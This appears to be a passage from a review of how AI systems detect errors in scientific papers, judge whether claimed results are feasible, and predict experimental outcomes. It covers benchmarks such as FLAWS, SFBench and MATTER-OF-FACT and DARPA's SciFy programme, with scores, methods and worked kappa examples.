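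*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) uses another record of real criticism, the peer reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2023 and 2024. Experts in machine learning marked each weakness a reviewer had raised, linked it to the claim it disputed and judged whether the criticism was valid. Models were good at classifying the weaknesses but worse than experts at identifying the disputed claim and at checking claims. Identifying the disputed claim matters because a complaint is useful to an editor only if it affects something the paper claims.

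### Errors planted on purpose

Admitted errors are rare and take a lot of work to collect, so many researchers plant errors in good papers instead. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers accepted in 2025 at ICML, another large AI conference. A language model listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The benchmark has 713 pairs of a paper and an error, some based on the same original paper. People who checked a sample judged 90 per cent of the errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97 per cent of those planted by GPT-5 to be valid.

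Each model received the altered PDF and returned up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. Its first passage contained the planted error in 9.0 per cent of cases, its first three in 19.2 per cent and its full list in 39.1 per cent. The other four models found between 19.8 and 35.2 per cent of the planted errors with their full lists.

These scores are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues asked the model that had planted each error to look for it in a fresh session, and discarded the error if the model found it. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors that reached this stage, or 53 per cent, although it knew that somebody had broken a claim. The benchmark therefore contains only errors that one model had already missed. That makes it useful for ranking models, but 39.1 per cent isn't an estimate of the share of errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers.

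Later models do better on similar tests. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30.

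Different models missed different errors. Together, the general-purpose models found 91, and adding two commercial tools brought the total to 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. One removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statements.

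Unlike in SPOT, running the same model again found no additional errors, perhaps because newer models are more consistent or because planted errors are less ambiguous than real ones. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 errors, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct.

Litvak's results are limited to psychology, but Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found something similar across eight subject areas on arXiv. Their best system detected 71.6 per cent of the planted errors. Its advantage over a single reading was largest, at 10 to 18 percentage points, for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. It had almost no advantage on small changes to mathematical symbols, which a model can often detect without the rest of the paper.

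Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both missed errors and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. There were four types of error, each in a subtle, a clear and a blatant version. A subtle numerical error might be a small difference between a number in the abstract and the same number in the main text, while a blatant one might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. The table gives the percentage of astrophysics errors that each of five systems found when given detailed instructions.

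| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |

Skepthical, the team's own system, combines several models, looks up the cited papers, checks equations with computer algebra and runs code to check numbers. Claude Code is a coding agent that used Claude Opus 4.7 in this test, so the two Claude rows show the effect of letting the same model run programs and open files. Claude Code found considerably more errors in numbers and mathematics than the model alone, but about as many general errors.

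Looking up sources made the biggest difference for citations. A paper that misquotes another may look consistent, and the mistake shows only when the two are compared. On the machine learning preprints, however, three other systems found slightly more citation errors than Skepthical, probably because their models already knew the literature. GPT-5.5 had the highest total on these preprints, at 81.1 per cent, but its lead over Skepthical's 76.7 per cent was not statistically significant.

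Some models' results depended heavily on the instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent of the astrophysics errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed. Two small models trained on peer reviews or error detection found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field they had trained on.

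The team also ran every system on clean copies of the papers. Most had a false-positive rate below 10 per cent, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. This is far better than SPOT's precision would suggest, but the team left out vague or debatable complaints. They also used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge whether complaints about mathematics were valid, which could favour Skepthical.

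### Why the scores are so far apart

Three of these tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found 55 per cent of the admitted proof errors, 42 per cent of the planted psychology errors, and 37 or 12 per cent of the planted astrophysics errors, depending on the instructions. These results don't measure the share of errors it would find in a newly submitted paper.

Researchers who plant errors in papers know exactly what they changed. They can plant as many as they like, in papers too recent for a model to have seen, and vary the type and severity to find a system's weaknesses. But the score depends on how hard they make the errors to find, as the discarded first version of Litvak's test and the filtering in FLAWS both show. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, so a system could also score well by finding types that researchers rarely make.

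An inserted error may also be unnaturally easy to detect. Changing one passage usually makes it disagree with another, whereas an author who has misunderstood something may repeat the mistake throughout the paper. Xi and colleagues tried to avoid such contradictions by letting the model alter several passages at once. On the other hand, a system may find a real mistake in the original paper and get no credit for it.

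Admitted errors are realistic, but a disproportionate number are probably easy to demonstrate, such as a duplicated image or a broken proof. SPOT has only two errors in experimental design and four in statistical reporting, although neither kind is rare in science. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would check a clinical trial. The answers are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

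### How many mistakes do published papers contain?

Another approach is to run a checker on published papers and have people examine what it finds. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues did this with 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR (a third large AI conference) and the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second reviewed each finding, removed those it classified as false and marked the ones that might affect a paper's results or mislead readers. The check excluded matters of judgement, such as novelty or the choice of experiments.

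The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. More than half of the flagged mistakes concerned mathematics. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Another had a flawed proof that different graphs always get different numerical representations.

To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. They had chosen these papers at random from those with at least one potentially serious flag, so precision could differ in other papers. They also planted 90 mistakes in papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60 per cent of them.

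The precision of 83 per cent is not directly comparable with SPOT's 6 per cent, because Bianchi and colleagues counted any genuine mistake, including a reference to the wrong table, while SPOT counted only the errors on its list. GPT-5 is also newer than o3, and the second model removed some false alarms. Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers considered 86 of them potentially serious and the checker chose 76, of which 62 were also among the researchers' 86.

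The number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer files could explain part of the rise at NeurIPS, because the conference began requiring appendices in the main PDF. However, flags also increased when the checker read only the first ten pages. This is reasonable evidence that papers now contain more mistakes, but the flags are not confirmed errors. The checker could also produce this trend by raising more false alarms on recent papers, for example if their mathematics had become harder.

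Almost every paper has some mistake, so asking a model whether a paper contains one is not very useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles had "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for over 90 per cent of the articles in six of the eight journals. An editor needs to know which errors matter, so a checker that can't rank them leaves the editor with most of the work.

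### Checks before and after publication

Two conferences have offered PAT to authors before the submission deadline: STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025, and ICML in January 2026. PAT reviewed over 4,700 submissions and sent its reports only to the authors. Authors know their own paper, so they can often dismiss a false alarm quickly, and they can still fix a real mistake in private.

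In a survey afterwards, 97 per cent of the STOC respondents and 92 per cent of those from ICML said they would use PAT again. About 12 per cent at STOC and 35 per cent at ICML said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author reported a simple bug that had "evaded us for months" and forced the team to change or add seven or eight pages. Only 56 per cent at STOC and 65 per cent at ICML considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and some authors complained that PAT had marked correct proofs as wrong. Only 857 people answered the survey, and those who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond.

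Other organisers have brought AI reports into the review process. The AI conference AAAI produced a clearly labelled AI review of every main-track submission for its 2026 meeting, in addition to the human reviews. In economics, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society announced a partnership with Refine.ink, a commercial checker, to add its assessments to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 errors for about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71 for 30 cents. But Refine.ink was the most useful addition to GPT-5.5, because it found many of the errors GPT-5.5 missed.

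Volunteers also check papers that are already in print. In 2016 Chris Hartgerink posted statcheck reports on about 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer. Some psychologists objected that automatic reports about their work were made public before anyone had checked them. The Black Spatula Project, which inspired Zhang and Abernethy's study, uses language models to look for errors in published papers. It is named after a 2024 study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils. The researchers had multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. This made people's exposure seem close to the safety limit when it was about a tenth of it.

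### Reviewing proofs for experts

When AI systems produce many candidate mathematical proofs and only a few are correct, an expert can't read them all, but a filter that is too strict might discard an important result. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore limit the share of valid proofs a filter may reject, for example to 5 per cent, and try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible within that limit. Experts then read the proofs that remain.

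The OSVerify system reviews proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, and it separates finding an error from confirming it. One part reads the whole proof, then splits it in half and the halves in half again, looking for possible errors in each piece while keeping the full proof available for context. This produces many false alarms, so a second part examines each suspected error several times and judges whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if at least one suspected error is judged serious in enough of those examinations.

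OSVerify is based on the idea that checking one alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues compared it with a simpler method, in which the same model judges the whole proof 16 times and the proof is rejected if the share of "reject" votes is high enough. They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for a model. On research-level problems, with at most 5 per cent of valid proofs rejected, voting rejected 35.9 per cent of the invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0 per cent. Training the second part raised this to 62.3 per cent. If one candidate proof in 20 were valid, experts would have to read about 14 proofs for each valid one with voting and about 9 with untrained OSVerify. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the researchers set the rejection threshold using valid proofs from the test itself.

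With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in real research. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 preprints from OpenAI, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. It found a significant mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions all held after corrections. These cases don't show how many false error reports the experts also had to read.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof in which OSVerify found a major error after another AI reviewer had examined the draft. GPT-6 Pro fixed the error and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also found a mistake in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years, after the draft had passed 12 rounds of AI review. Several AI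 reviews that find no errors are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because similar models can all miss the same error.

Translating mathematics into Lean exposes another kind of error. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that 7 of 50 papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

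## Can a program judge whether a proposed result is feasible?

Unlike the checks described so far, a feasibility check often cannot start from a published abstract, table or manuscript, because nobody has yet made the material or built the device. Programs judge such claims better than chance, but they have not matched experts in published tests. Extra evidence helps them less than one might expect and can even make their judgments worse.

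### What counts as feasible

In SFBench, a result is feasible if a skilled, well-resourced team could achieve it today, so a verdict can become outdated. Costello and colleagues therefore argue that a feasibility benchmark needs a date, and that any program being tested should use only information available by then. Their experts weigh theoretical limits, technological limits and existing evidence. One of their examples is the claim that adding gallium makes an iron alloy tougher. Gallium melts at 29.8 °C, so it is liquid at the temperatures used to make the alloy. The liquid seeps along the boundaries between the metal's crystals and makes the alloy easier to fracture, so the claim scores −2.

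Even so, a score is still an expert's opinion, partly because the expert has to decide which aspects of a claim are crucial.

Other researchers use "feasible" differently. For Jansen and colleagues, a claim is feasible if the paper it came from supports it. Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, ask whether a claim fits established knowledge and whether experiments could support or refute it. *TIGER* (2026) rates research ideas from 0 to 4 on whether researchers could carry out the study and evaluate its central claim. Its instructions tell the rater not to mark an idea down just for being ambitious or expensive. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which covers only machine learning, the question is whether a proposed study has sound methods.

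These definitions can lead to opposite answers. A study of gallium in iron would be cheap and would settle the question, so the study is feasible, but the result it sets out to find is not.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Many systems split the claim into parts that can be tested, gather evidence or run a calculation for each part, and combine the verdicts. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives an example from one of the SciFy teams, in which a rival country claims to have armour made of a self-repairing material. The armour would have to stay solid in equatorial jungle and on polar tundra, which a program can check in the literature or with a simulation. If the material would be liquid on a hot summer day, the claim fails, and the program doesn't need to check whether the material can repair itself.

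Costello and colleagues count an explanation of an infeasible claim as complete if it demonstrates one reason for failure, since one failed part is enough to reject a claim. An explanation of a feasible claim has to cover everything the expert considers crucial, because accepting the claim requires every important part to hold.

A result can be infeasible even if each part of it is possible. One SFBench claim is that a manufacturer could coat carbon cloth with lithium manganese iron phosphate, a battery material, at a loading of 3 milliamp-hours per square centimetre with only 3 per cent binder, and then flex the cloth repeatedly without cracking the coating. Coating the cloth, reaching that loading and using so little binder may each be manageable, but a thick coating with little binder is more likely to crack, so the difficulty is probably in the combination. The expert scored the claim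 −1. DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), the call for proposals that started the programme, asks for systems that also judge whether the parts are compatible and work together.

Combining the verdicts is difficult because the parts of a claim are rarely independent. If a claim has five independent parts and each is 90 per cent likely to hold, the whole claim is only 59 per cent likely (0.9⁵). Multiplying the probabilities this way underestimates the claim's likelihood if two parts rely on the same mechanism, and overestimates it if they conflict, as thickness and flexibility do.

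A program also has to separate what a text claims from what it only proposes. *NSF-SciFy* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 114,000 claims and 145,000 research proposals from about 16,000 abstracts of materials research grants. When prompted for claims alone, the model often listed planned work as established fact. Prompting it for claims and proposals together reduced this mistake.

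A program can gather evidence by searching the literature for each part of a claim. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a model reads each paper and extracts every fact that bears on the claim or its parts. For each fact, it records whether the fact supports the claim, how clearly the paper states it, and the source paper, so that a person can trace it.

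Simulations take more effort, so *SimulRAG* (2025) describes a way to use them selectively. The program writes several answers to a scientific question, splits them into small claims and estimates how confident it is in each. It then uses a simulator to check the claims that fall below a confidence threshold, if the simulator covers them. One drawback is that the simulator never checks false claims the program is confident about.

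*SMART* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2026) starts from the things a claim mentions rather than from its separate assertions. One of its examples is the claim that deleting the gene for a protein called JAM-A makes the gut less permeable, or leaky. The program picks out up to five relevant things, such as the protein and the gut's permeability, and has a language model act as an expert on each. The model writes pairs of opposing statements, such as that JAM-A promotes the tight seals between cells in the gut lining and that it inhibits them. The program checks which statements are true and whether they support or oppose the claim, then reasons from those that remain. JAM-A does promote the seals, so deleting it should make the gut leakier, and the claim is false. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, reasoned without these statements, it called the claim true and referred vaguely to "studies" that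 supported it.

### DARPA's SciFy programme

DARPA's SciFy programme is the largest organised test of this approach. Scientific American introduces it with a claim Chinese researchers made in late 2022, that today's fairly basic quantum computers could in principle break widely used encryption. Some experts doubted the claim, but the US military still had to decide how seriously to take it. DARPA wants to avoid being surprised by a real advance or wasting money on a false one.

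The programme lasts 32 months and has three rounds, called sprints, on materials science, AI and quantum computing. DARPA chose this order because it considers each field more complex than the one before. Several teams build systems, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Costello and colleagues work, tests them. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) participates. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), leads another team, with researchers from Stony Brook, Texas at Austin and Cambridge. UMBC says the team received $3.8 million. Jansen, at the University of Arizona, also has SciFy funding.

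DARPA wanted the systems' agreement with experts, measured by kappa, to reach 0.4 in the first sprint, 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DARPA also wanted the systems to outperform the best existing AI methods in each sprint, and to split claims into parts with accuracy of 80, 90 and then 95 per cent.

In the materials sprint, the teams had 48 hours to assess more than 200 claims. One claim was that additives containing fluorine would let lithium-ion batteries run at up to 10 volts, more than twice the roughly 4.2 volts that ordinary lithium-ion cells charge to. According to Scientific American, every team achieved "moderate" agreement with the experts, a term researchers commonly use for kappas between 0.41 and 0.60. This met DARPA's goal for the first sprint.

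Clayton Kerce, who leads GTRI's work, also recalled that the experts "changed their assessment 19 percent of the time" because of the AI analysis. He attributed this to the systems' ability to connect far more information than a person can hold in mind. That may be right, but he gave the figure from memory, his own system was in the test, and DARPA was still compiling the official numbers. Experts can also be persuaded by an incorrect explanation. A better test would show the disputed claims to other experts who hadn't seen the AI's reasoning. If DARPA measured agreement after the experts had changed their scores, those changes would have raised the result.

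In spring 2026 DARPA was still evaluating the AI sprint, and quantum computing was to follow. GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (September 2026) describes the institute as a top performer but gives no scores for any sprint. The public evidence from SciFy is therefore still mainly about materials science.

GTRI's system, FARSCAPE, splits a claim into smaller ones and assigns them to as many as 16 agents, which work separately and at the same time. One might search the literature while another tests the claim against established physics or builds a formal chain of reasoning. A main agent then compares their findings, rechecks the evidence and tries to resolve contradictions. It produces a rating between "highly feasible" and "highly infeasible", along with its reasons, its main sources and any questions it couldn't answer. A human analyst can inspect the process and redirect the agents.

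FARSCAPE can also repeat an assessment daily, weekly or monthly, which is sensible because verdicts can become outdated. To save effort, it can rerun only the agent whose field has changed. Kerce acknowledges that some of the information the agents find is irrelevant, and the system has to work out which pieces to use. DARPA has asked GTRI to help build a related tool, Tech Council in a Box, to screen proposals that researchers submit to the agency.

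### How closely do programs agree with experts?

SFBench came out of the first SciFy sprint. Ten experts wrote its 197 claims: 61 about lightweight aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about A15 superconductors. They first practised on a language model to learn what kinds of claim were difficult for it.

The experts found it much easier to write challenging infeasible claims than feasible ones. For an infeasible claim, they could describe an alloy with so much of one element that it would be brittle, then claim that somebody had used it where the metal has to bend. New feasible claims were usually either obvious or impossible to settle without an experiment. SFBench may therefore be a better test of whether a program can spot an impossible result than of whether it can recognise a surprising possible one.

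An expert gave a −2 to the claim about superconducting alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum. The claim has four parts: that somebody has made the alloys, that they have the A15 structure, that they superconduct, and that they do so at up to 5.18 K. The expert's explanation deals only with superconductivity, which the magnetism of iron, cobalt and nickel would disrupt. A15 materials are especially vulnerable because their superconductivity depends on crystal vibrations binding electrons strongly into pairs. The expert adds that the three magnetic metals could make up as much as 80 per cent of the alloy, so conventional superconductivity would be very unlikely to survive.

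This is a strong argument, though not a proof. The claim doesn't give the proportions of the metals, so 80 per cent is an upper limit. Some compounds of iron do superconduct, apparently by a different mechanism. Nothing suggests that this alloy would do the same, but the possibility is a reason to state the verdict with 95 per cent confidence instead of certainty.

A program that scores this claim −1 is nearly right, while one that scores it +2 is badly wrong. Plain accuracy would treat the two answers alike. SFBench therefore uses quadratic weighted kappa:

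κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of claims that the expert scored i and the program scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the expected share after randomly shuffling the program's scores among the claims. The top of the fraction is the average squared difference between the program's scores and the expert's, and the bottom is the same average after shuffling. Squaring makes a miss by four points count 16 times as much as a miss by one.

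Suppose an expert and two programs score five claims:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Program A | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Program B | +2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

Both programs match the expert on three claims out of five. Program A misses the other two by one point each, so its average squared difference is (1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. Shuffling its scores would give an average of 2.8, so its kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.8 = 0.86. Program B misses two claims by four points each, which gives (16 + 16) / 5 = 6.4, compared with 4 after shuffling. Its kappa is 1 − 6.4/4 = −0.6, which is worse than chance. A program that scored every claim 0 would have a kappa of 0.

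Costello and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. Newer models agreed more closely with the experts, but none matched the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.74 after they had revised disputed claims. Each model gave similar scores across three runs, so its disagreements with the experts were mostly consistent rather than random.

The team also had experts grade explanations for correctness and completeness, because a program can reach the right score for a bad reason. Vallurupalli and Ferraro found in November 2026 that this happens often. They simplified SFBench by dropping the claims that experts had scored 0 and treating the other 183 as either supported or refuted. They then tested a range of mostly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models frequently rejected a claim just because they had no evidence for it. This is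 a poor reason to call a new material infeasible, since there may be no literature about it either way, but the answer still counts as correct whenever the claim is infeasible.

Vallurupalli and Ferraro therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the models' reasons for rejecting infeasible claims, and gave no credit where the reasons were inadequate. Across SFBench and two sets of SciFact claims, this lowered scores by 3.5 to 46.3 per cent when the models only reasoned step by step, and by 0.6 to 26.1 per cent when they used SMART's opposing statements. After this correction, SMART scored on average about 10 per cent higher than step-by-step reasoning on SFBench. Adding ordinary web search results to the prompt worked much less well than SMART because the search returned too much irrelevant material.

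These results come from models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better on SFBench and be less likely to reject unfamiliar claims.

### Predicting results that researchers later published

Expert opinions are expensive to collect and can be wrong, so Jansen and colleagues used published results instead in MATTER-OF-FACT. They started with 24,000 arXiv papers in materials science and superconductivity from January 2022 onwards. After filtering by licence, length and format, they chose 500 papers, 125 each on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read each paper and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false or infeasible. The researchers told it not to give the false claims away with words such as "not". This produced about 8,400 claims, 4,400 of them for testing. A materials scientist checked 100 claims against the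 papers and, after a second look at disputed cases, agreed with 99 of the labels.

Because the knowledge cutoff excludes the source paper, a program has to predict which claims turned out to be true, and the correct answers can differ from an expert's judgement of feasibility. Mohammadi and colleagues discuss the MATTER-OF-FACT claim that adding a little germanium to the superconductor LaRu₃Si₂ raises its transition temperature from 6.6 to 7.1 K. The researchers who tried it found no increase, so the claim counts as infeasible. But an increase of half a degree would not have violated any known limit, and an expert might reasonably have scored the claim 0 or +1 beforehand. Another claim is that growing tantalum films on sapphire at higher temperatures improves their structure but worsens their performance at microwave frequencies. Experiments confirmed this, although one might expect better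 structure to improve performance. Jansen and colleagues accept that a perfect score is probably impossible, because many claims can only be settled by experiment. They point out that the most important results are often surprising.

They tested three models in 2025, each with several methods. The table gives the percentage of claims that each judged correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
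|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65 | 58 | 70 |
| Reasoning with 20 solved examples | 66 | 71 | 72 |
| Examples, then reviewing its own answer | 67 | 71 | 66 |
| Examples and retrieval | 68 | 71 | 71 |
| Examples and code | 64 | 68 | 63 |

Showing o4-mini 20 solved examples produced the largest gain, raising its score by 13 points. Twenty examples can't teach much materials science, so they probably helped mainly by showing what the benchmark counts as infeasible.

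Retrieval changed the overall scores by no more than two points, but it greatly changed which claims the models got wrong. With examples alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right about 87 per cent of the true claims and 56 per cent of the false ones. With retrieval, these figures were 64 and 77 per cent. o4-mini also rejected more claims. Both models probably treated a failure to find earlier support as evidence against a claim, as Vallurupalli and Ferraro found models doing on SFBench. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, instead accepted more claims with retrieval.

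Writing and running code lowered scores by two to nine points. This is weak evidence against simulation in general, because Jansen and colleagues had to keep costs down and gave each program only one attempt at writing the code and ten minutes to run it. Many useful simulations of materials take far longer, and a scientist would normally correct the code after seeing the first results.

All the models scored 8 to 19 points lower on claims about quantities, such as whether an additive will add 12 per cent to a battery's capacity, than on qualitative ones, such as whether the additive will help at all. Predicting outcomes directly appears to be harder still. Scale Labs lists the best model at about 25 per cent on the SciPredict benchmark.

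Mohammadi and colleagues published newer scores in April 2026, using 615 claims from the same benchmark. Given only the claim, GPT-5.1 was right 68 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67, Grok 4.1 Fast 65, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64 and GPT-4o 60. None beat the 72 per cent from 2025, but these models received no solved examples and were tested on a different selection of claims. The scores suggest slow progress on this task up to GPT-5.1, but all five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how a model from late 2026 would do.

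### Does more evidence help?

Mohammadi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which kind of evidence helps a model judge a claim. A language model read each claim's source paper and summarised up to ten experiments (what the researchers tested and measured) and up to five outcomes (what they found). The models then judged each claim with no evidence, with experiments, with outcomes or with both. In some runs they received a random half of the evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

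| Model | Claim only | Half the experiments | All experiments | Half the outcomes | All outcomes | All of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 67 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 48 | 53 | 69 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 53 | 57 | 67 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 55 | 57 | 68 | 66 | 66 |

Descriptions of experiments made four of the five models worse at judging feasibility, and providing half the descriptions lowered scores more than providing all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67 per cent to 48 per cent, slightly below chance. GPT-5.1, the exception, did best when given all the descriptions.

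Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes are more reliable evidence than experiments, and the table clearly supports this. It gives much weaker support to their suggestion that outcomes improve on what a model already knows. Only GPT-4o gained more than two points from the full set of outcomes, and most scores varied by three to five points between runs. The study also measured the correlation between each model's answers and the correct ones, and on this measure all five models did slightly worse with all the outcomes than with none.

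That result is strange, because the outcomes come from the same paper that settles the claim. In Jansen and colleagues' tests, o4-mini was right 96 per cent of the time when it could read the whole source paper. Mohammadi and colleagues' five models differ considerably in ability, yet all scored between 64 and 66 per cent when given the outcomes. This suggests that the summaries often left out the detail that decides the claim, such as an exact temperature or composition. That explanation is uncertain, because the team checked a sample of summaries by hand and reports examples that were mostly accurate and complete.

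To explain why a description of an experiment would make a model worse at judging feasibility, Mohammadi and colleagues propose that models respond to a match in topic regardless of whether the experiment tests the claim. In their example, a trial in which people drank litres of extra water looks relevant to the claim that one extra glass a day lowers blood pressure, but it tests a different dose. An outcome leaves less room for this mistake because it shows whether the effect occurred and in which direction.

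Their second set of claims supports this explanation. Cited papers back up every claim in this set, so the correct answer is always "feasible". Here, experiment descriptions improved the scores of all four models they had previously harmed. GPT-4o's score rose from 79 to 98 per cent, while GPT-5.1's stayed at 84. The simplest reading is that a list of relevant experiments makes most of these models more likely to answer "feasible", whether or not the claim is true. This raises the score when every claim is true and lowers it when half are false.

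Partial evidence can lead a model to worse judgments than no evidence, for a related reason. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a model given only part of the evidence adopts whatever conclusion that part seems to support, when it should become less certain. Their instructions may have contributed, because they told the models to base their decisions on the evidence provided and to choose the better-supported label even when that evidence was insufficient. A model that would otherwise have judged a claim implausible might have accepted it because three experiment descriptions seemed to fit. The test also had no "uncertain" answer, which a careful scientist would often give after reading half the evidence.

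This matters for systems such as FARSCAPE because a literature search nearly always returns partial evidence. They need to check whether each paper tests the claim, and to rely on general knowledge when none does.

### What a weak filter is worth

A program that is right about 70 per cent of the time can still save money if most of the ideas it examines are bad. GTRI wants to use FARSCAPE to choose which candidate materials robotic laboratories should test, because AI systems now propose far more than the laboratories can handle.

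Jansen and colleagues give an example in which only 1 per cent of hypotheses are true, which would be 10 out of 1,000. With retrieval, o4-mini recognised 60 per cent of the true claims and 82 per cent of the false ones. At those rates, it would keep 6 of the 10 true hypotheses and about 178 of the 990 false ones. A laboratory that tested only the hypotheses it kept would run about 184 experiments instead of 1,000, and would make one discovery in about every 31 experiments instead of one in every 100.

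Claude 3.7 Sonnet with solved examples had the highest accuracy in the benchmark, but it would be a less efficient filter. It would keep about 9 of the true hypotheses and 436 of the false ones, which is about one discovery for every 50 experiments. It is the better choice only if missing a discovery is worse than running the extra experiments.

The savings could be smaller in practice. A language model deliberately wrote the benchmark's false claims, and the failed ideas of a good hypothesis generator may look more plausible. The hypotheses that a filter wrongly rejects are also unlikely to be random, because a program that judges ideas by how well they fit earlier work will probably discard the most surprising discoveries first.

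## Can a program predict how an experiment will turn out?

Predicting the result of an experiment is a stricter test than judging feasibility, because a measurement can show whether the prediction was right. An expert can defend calling a new battery electrolyte feasible even if the first attempt to make it fails, but a prediction that it will conduct better than an existing electrolyte can be checked by measuring both. Programs now predict many results better than chance, and sometimes as well as experts do. Their main weakness is that they can't identify which of their predictions are likely to be right.

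### Choosing between two abstracts

In 2024, Luo and colleagues built BrainBench, an early test of this kind, from neuroscience abstracts. According to *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote the result in a published abstract and left the background and methods unchanged. The program being tested then had to pick the original. Luo and colleagues reported that language models did this better than human experts.

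BrainBench showed that a model can recognise which of two results fits a described experiment. The correct answer was always one of the two texts the model was given, so the test did not establish that the model could have predicted the result. An altered result may also fit badly with the rest of the abstract, which gives the model a clue that a scientist planning an experiment wouldn't have. Wen and colleagues consider the task easy because even a small model, Llama-2-7B, scored over 80 per cent after extra training.

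AI models are much better at recognising the method behind a scientific advance than at proposing it. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on advances published after the models' training data ended. Given four options, GPT-5.4 picked the method that led to the advance 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the researchers had done.

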